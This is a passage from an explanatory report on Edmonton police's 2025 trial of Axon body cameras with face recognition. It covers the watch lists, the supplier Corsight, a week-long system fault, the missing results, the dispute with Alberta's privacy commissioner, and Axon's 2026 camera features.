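Smith also cited finding missing people, especially children, as a use for the technology. This may be the most appealing use, but Edmonton's lists consisted of people with safety warnings or serious warrants. Smith's preference for few false positives also doesn't suit searches for missing people particularly well, since the board had seen a case for tolerating more false positives in them.

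London offers better evidence that face recognition can help police catch offenders. The Metropolitan Police credited live face recognition with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, including more than 100 of sex offenders, and said that over 1,400 people had been charged or cautioned. The force also defeated a human rights challenge to its policy in court. Its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, argued that the question was now why police would choose *not* to use the technology. These benefits are substantial, though some of those people might have been arrested anyway, and the cameras were placed at chosen sites rather than worn by officers.

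### The objections and Axon's replies

Barry Friedman, the ethics board's former chair, told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea", but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted a clear indication of benefit, rigorous scientific testing and deliberation by local legislators, and said the decision was "certainly not" one for vendors. Axon said the Edmonton trial was research to establish how well the technology worked and what safeguards it needed. That partly meets Friedman's demand for testing, but the trial did not meet his demand for public debate, because Axon and the police announced it on the day that Alberta's privacy commissioner received their privacy impact assessment.

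EFF objected to the surveillance itself. It warned that police could quickly identify people at a lawful protest, and could connect anyone who came within view of an officer to a mass of other personal data. It wanted communities to ban police face recognition altogether, or at least keep it off body cameras. Axon replied to this kind of concern by promising to discard faces that match nobody on the list. That would protect most passers-by if police kept the list short, but police who wanted to identify protesters could add them to it, and greater accuracy would make identifying them easier.

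Temitope Oriola, a criminologist at the University of Alberta, was more open to the experiment. He thought the technology might be an improvement, but said nobody yet knew. He also said Edmonton's police had a sometimes "frosty" relationship with Indigenous and Black residents, who had the most to lose if the system worked better for some groups than others. Axon responded to concerns about bias by pointing to human review, though it said it was still learning what training and oversight the reviewers would need.

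Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, argued that Edmonton was turning a tool for police accountability into one for "mass surveillance of members of the public", as Malwarebytes reported. Privacy International had made much the same argument about body cameras years earlier. The argument is especially strong in Alberta, which made the cameras compulsory for all its police in 2023, partly so that the public could see how officers behaved. Smith replied that short lists and strict rules could protect the wider public's privacy. But residents had accepted the cameras as a way to hold the police accountable, and nobody had asked them whether the cameras should also scan their faces.

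## The Edmonton trial and what followed in 2026

On 3 December 2025, up to 50 Edmonton officers who already wore Axon cameras began using cameras that could match faces. The police planned to run the test until the end of the month, and only in daylight. A year later, there are no public figures for how often the system was right. Much of what the public knows about how the trial went comes from emails and documents that CBC News obtained.

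### How the trial worked

The cameras matched faces automatically, but only while they were actively recording, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Officers normally leave their cameras in a passive mode and switch to active recording, which has a higher resolution, when they respond to a call. According to the service's public FAQ, *Body Worn Video Cameras*, officers should start recording once they realise that an encounter is investigative or related to enforcement.

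Reports differ on how close a person had to be. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* put the distance at 13 feet, and Malwarebytes put it at four. Thirteen feet is almost exactly four metres, so the four-foot figure is probably a unit error. The police announcement gave no distance. At four feet the camera would mostly capture the person the officer was talking to, but at 13 feet it would also capture relatives, witnesses and people walking past.

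The system compared these faces with mugshots the police already held. The Record reported that the images went to a police database, while Malwarebytes reported that they went to a cloud service. Both could be true, since police often store data on a company's servers, but the police did not say in their announcement where the comparison took place.

Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* called this "operator-initiated" facial recognition, because an officer had to start the recording. The label is a little misleading, because British police generally use it for an officer photographing one particular person to identify them, whereas the Edmonton software checked everyone in range once the officer began recording. Officers are trained to tell people that they are recording, and a red light flashes on the camera, but a bystander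 would not learn from either that software was also comparing their face with a watch list.

Officers received no alerts, an arrangement the police called "Silent Mode". Specially trained officers later reviewed the footage and checked each possible match. This was safer than live use because a false match could not lead an officer to stop or confront anyone on the spot.

False positives are easy to count this way, since a reviewer only has to check whether each match is correct. Counting false negatives takes more work, because someone has to go back through the video and find the people on the list whom the system failed to match. The police could do this, because officers usually learn the names of the people they deal with, but their announcement did not say whether they would.

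The police said they would delete the still images used for matching after the test period and keep the original video under their usual rules. If non-matching faces were discarded immediately, as Smith promised, only stills of possible matches would have remained to delete.

Deleting the stills protects people less than it might seem to, because the police can still search the video. They tell the public that body camera footage may be used with their existing face recognition system. Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition* identifies that system as NEC's NeoFace Reveal. The force uses it for criminal investigations, with a mugshot database it shares with Calgary's police.

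### The watch list

Kurt Martin, the acting superintendent, said at a press conference on 2 December that the police used two lists. The larger had 6,341 people whom the police had given a "flag or caution". The Associated Press reported that the categories included "violent or assaultive", "armed and dangerous", "weapons", "escape risk" and "high-risk offender". The smaller list added 724 people with at least one warrant for a serious crime, such as murder, aggravated assault or robbery.

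The list had 7,065 people in total, or roughly seven per thousand Edmonton residents, although some of them may live elsewhere. About 90% were on it because of a safety flag, not because the police were looking for them.

The warrant list fits Axon's stated aim of covering only people with serious offences, but it is less clear that the flag list does. The police described the flags as coming from "previous interactions" and gave no indication in their announcement that a person needed a conviction to be flagged. They also did not explain how long a flag lasts or whether people can challenge it. The list was therefore much broader than the small "most wanted" list that the ethics board had already found difficult in 2019.

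The police had a sensible reason to include flags, because a warning about someone with a history of violence is arguably more useful to an officer than a warrant for an old robbery. But if the cameras ever send live alerts, most will be about people the police have no current reason to arrest.

The list contained about 7,000 people, a figure some later accounts mistakenly gave as the number of offenders the system had scanned. The police have not disclosed how many people the cameras scanned or the list's make-up by race, age or sex.

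### The supplier and the fault

Axon had withheld the name of the face recognition supplier. On 13 April 2026, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) revealed that it was Corsight AI, an Israeli company.

The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software on video from London streets, and the good results are reasonable evidence that Axon picked a capable supplier. They do not show how well the software works on a camera worn by a moving officer, and it is not clear that Edmonton had the same version.

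Police in Essex, England, paused their use of Corsight's software after an initial assessment warned of potential demographic bias, Biometric Update reported. The company has also received a mark of trust from the British Standards Institution after an independent assessment.

CBC News also noted reports that Corsight's technology had been used for mass surveillance in Gaza. These reports have no bearing on the software's accuracy, but some residents would surely have wanted to raise them before their police used it. They could not do so while Axon withheld Corsight's name.

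The documents also revealed that a "critical fault" stopped the system from matching faces for a week, about a quarter of the planned trial. The police asked for a three-week extension into January. It is unclear whether they got it, or what caused the fault. An outage matters little in a silent test, but officers who relied on alerts would need to know at once that the system had stopped working.

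Smith had promised to communicate each stage of the work "with clarity and appropriate visibility". The public instead learned about the supplier, the outage and the extension request from a news organisation, more than three months after the trial was due to end.

### No published results

There are no public results from the trial, such as the number of matches, error rates or a breakdown by group. The police had said that the force's Chief's Committee and the Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, would review the findings and then consider further testing in 2026. In April the commission's chair, Ben Henderson, still expected the police to issue a report before taking any further action.

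Edmonton Police Service's *EPS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a slide presentation from March, lists the trial as one of eight highlights under the goal "Innovate and Advance", next to a new policy on responsible AI. The slides give no findings. The Edmonton Police Commission's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 22 January record no reports from the police that month beyond the chief's regular update, which did not list the trial. The commission discussed the annual report on 16 April, three days after the CBC story. The minutes of that meeting mention questions about traffic deaths, response times and diversity, but not about face recognition.

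Even full results might not say much about bias, because the trial was small. Suppose that each of the 50 officers worked 15 daytime shifts and recorded 20 faces within range on each one. The cameras would scan 15,000 faces. The London test used a watch list of 18,000, and a shorter list gives fewer chances for a false match. If false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list, the London rate of one per 5,700 unlisted people becomes about one in 14,500 for a list the size of Edmonton's:

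5,700 × 18,000 ÷ 7,065 ≈ 14,500

The whole trial would then produce about one false alert. Body cameras would probably do worse than the fixed cameras in London. But even an error rate ten times higher would produce only about ten false alerts, which is too few to tell whether the system made more mistakes with Indigenous or Black residents than with white ones.

The trial could have shown that the system failed badly, or that cold weather and low sun made it useless. It was much less suited to showing that the system worked equally well for everyone, which was one of the ethics board's conditions. Axon would need a test more like the London one to show that, with hundreds of volunteers of known age, sex and ethnicity.

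### The dispute with the privacy commissioner

Alberta's privacy law requires public bodies to prepare a privacy impact assessment, a document setting out privacy risks and safeguards, for projects that collect highly sensitive personal data. The police's assessment reached the office of Diane McLeod, Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, on the afternoon of Tuesday 2 December, according to an Edmonton Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. The police announced the trial that same day and started it the next day.

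McLeod objected that the police had gone ahead without her approval. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports her saying that "there is no exception in the act for pilots" and that the law applies whenever a public body collects, uses or discloses personal information. The police replied that section 7 of the regulations under the Protection of Privacy Act requires only the "submission" of an assessment and "does not specify a need to await feedback" before a proof of concept.

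McLeod was right that a trial on real people involves real personal data, and the police did not deny that they had to file an assessment. The two sides disagreed about whether the police then had to wait for permission. If the regulation requires no more than what the police quoted, their reading is plausible, because a duty to submit a document is not obviously a duty to obtain permission.

Submitting the assessment the afternoon before the trial started was still a poor way to use the process. The police said they had submitted it to make sure that the trial was fair and respected people's privacy and the law, but the regulator could do little to ensure that in so little time. McLeod warned that her review might not finish until after the trial had ended, and that is evidently what happened. The police have not publicly explained why the trial had to happen in December, an odd month for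 a test that needed daylight.

Filing the assessment also did not settle whether the trial was lawful. McLeod told CBC that she was particularly concerned about accuracy and that the police would have to show that the technology met the act's standards. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that the documents CBC obtained raised other privacy concerns, including wording that could allow the sharing of sensitive data.

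The assessment states that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms limits how police can collect biometric data, but the police concluded that they could use face recognition on body cameras under stringent controls. Kate Robertson, a lawyer and researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, and Henderson disagreed. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson calls the trial "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she has observed in Canada.

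Scanning bystanders is probably the hardest part for the police to justify. An officer at the scene of a reported assault may have good grounds to identify the suspect, but it is harder to see the grounds for checking everyone else within 13 feet. Discarding their images quickly reduces the intrusion, but the system has to analyse each face before it can discard the image.

McLeod declined to comment further until she had completed her review. Taproot Edmonton reported in mid-April 2026 that the review was still going on. There is no public sign that she has finished it since, so it is not known what gaps, if any, she found in the assessment.

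In February 2020 McLeod's predecessor, Jill Clayton, had criticised the force over its use of Clearview AI, a company that built its face database from photographs on the internet. Clayton said in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Commissioner Comments on Edmonton Police Service’s Use of Clearview AI’s Facial Recognition* (2020) that the police had not been forthcoming. Her office learned that some employees had used the product only when a data breach had already exposed the company's client list. In 2025, by contrast, the police announced the trial and filed the paperwork, though only just in time.

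### What debate came first

Henderson told CBC that the police commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and had no objections, because it was only a proof of concept to collect data for further assessment. The commission is independent of the force, so its review counts as oversight, but the review does not seem to have happened in public.

The Edmonton Police Commission's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 18 September contain no item on face recognition and no separate police report. The commission's Technology Committee would have been a natural place to discuss the trial, since its duties include evaluating the privacy risks and "ethical implications of emerging technologies" (Edmonton Police Commission, *Technology Committee*), but it did not meet that month. The commission also met in closed session on 18 September and may have reviewed the project there. The commission's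 *Public Agenda October 16 2025* (2025) lists a presentation on language services but again no police report.

There is no sign that the city council debated the trial beforehand either, so residents had no evident opportunity to object before it was announced on 2 December, the day before the cameras were to go live. Friedman's complaint about a lack of public deliberation looks well founded on this record.

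The commission's reason for not objecting is also weaker than it sounds. The cameras scanned people who had not agreed to take part, even if a silent test carries less risk than live alerts. The police could have begun with volunteers, or at least held a public meeting first, and still learned as much about whether the equipment worked.

Falling public confidence gave the police some reason to take more care. Pixel Envy notes that about 54% of people surveyed in 2025 expressed confidence in the force, compared with roughly 90% between 2009 and 2016. The newer survey offered a neutral answer, which 22% chose, so the real fall is probably smaller than the gap between those figures.

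### After Edmonton

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence of a second phase in Edmonton or of another police force testing face matching on Axon cameras. Axon also does not appear to have announced any of the later tests that Smith had in mind. A small, unannounced trial could still have taken place.

Edmonton's police were still telling the public in August 2026 that "there is no facial recognition technology built into the cameras". They may have gone back to ordinary cameras after the trial, or the statement may be out of date, since the page it appears on describes the 2024 camera rollout as still under way.

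Axon's main new camera of 2026 is the Body 5. In its announcement of 24 October, Axon (2026) advertised 25 times the AI processing power of its earlier body cameras, 20% more battery life than the previous generation, better connectivity and clearer video in low light. Axon did not mention face matching in the announcement, even to rule it out.

The hardware would make face matching easier to add. Clearer low-light video should help with one of the ethics board's worries from 2019. A faster processor could let the camera do more of the comparison itself, so it would not have to send images of passers-by elsewhere. Axon says the extra power is for "current and future AI features directly on the body camera", and that the more expensive Body 5 Pro will gain new AI capabilities as they become available. Face matching is one of many features that would fit that description, and a camera maker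 would want a faster chip anyway.

Two of the features Axon announced come close to what Edmonton's police wanted from face matching. The Body 5 Pro has an extra lens for scanning a driver's licence, which lets an officer search for warrants in seconds without going back to the car. The scan identifies a person from a document rather than their face. People generally know when they have handed over a licence, and the scan does not check bystanders. It doesn't help when someone has no licence or refuses to show it, and it can't warn an officer about someone at a distance.

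The other feature is part of Axon Guardian, a new set of AI tools for cameras. Guardian can analyse live video from a Body 4 or Body 5, detect a possible conflict and send an alert to Fusus, Axon's live video platform. A person then watches the livestream and decides whether the officer needs help. The feature has the same aim of officer safety, but it analyses what people are doing without identifying them. With it, Axon is building a way to send live AI alerts from body cameras to a human reviewer, which a face matching product would also need.

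Axon announced Body 5 and Guardian without saying when they would be generally available. There is no public evidence that it has put a face matching product for body cameras on sale.
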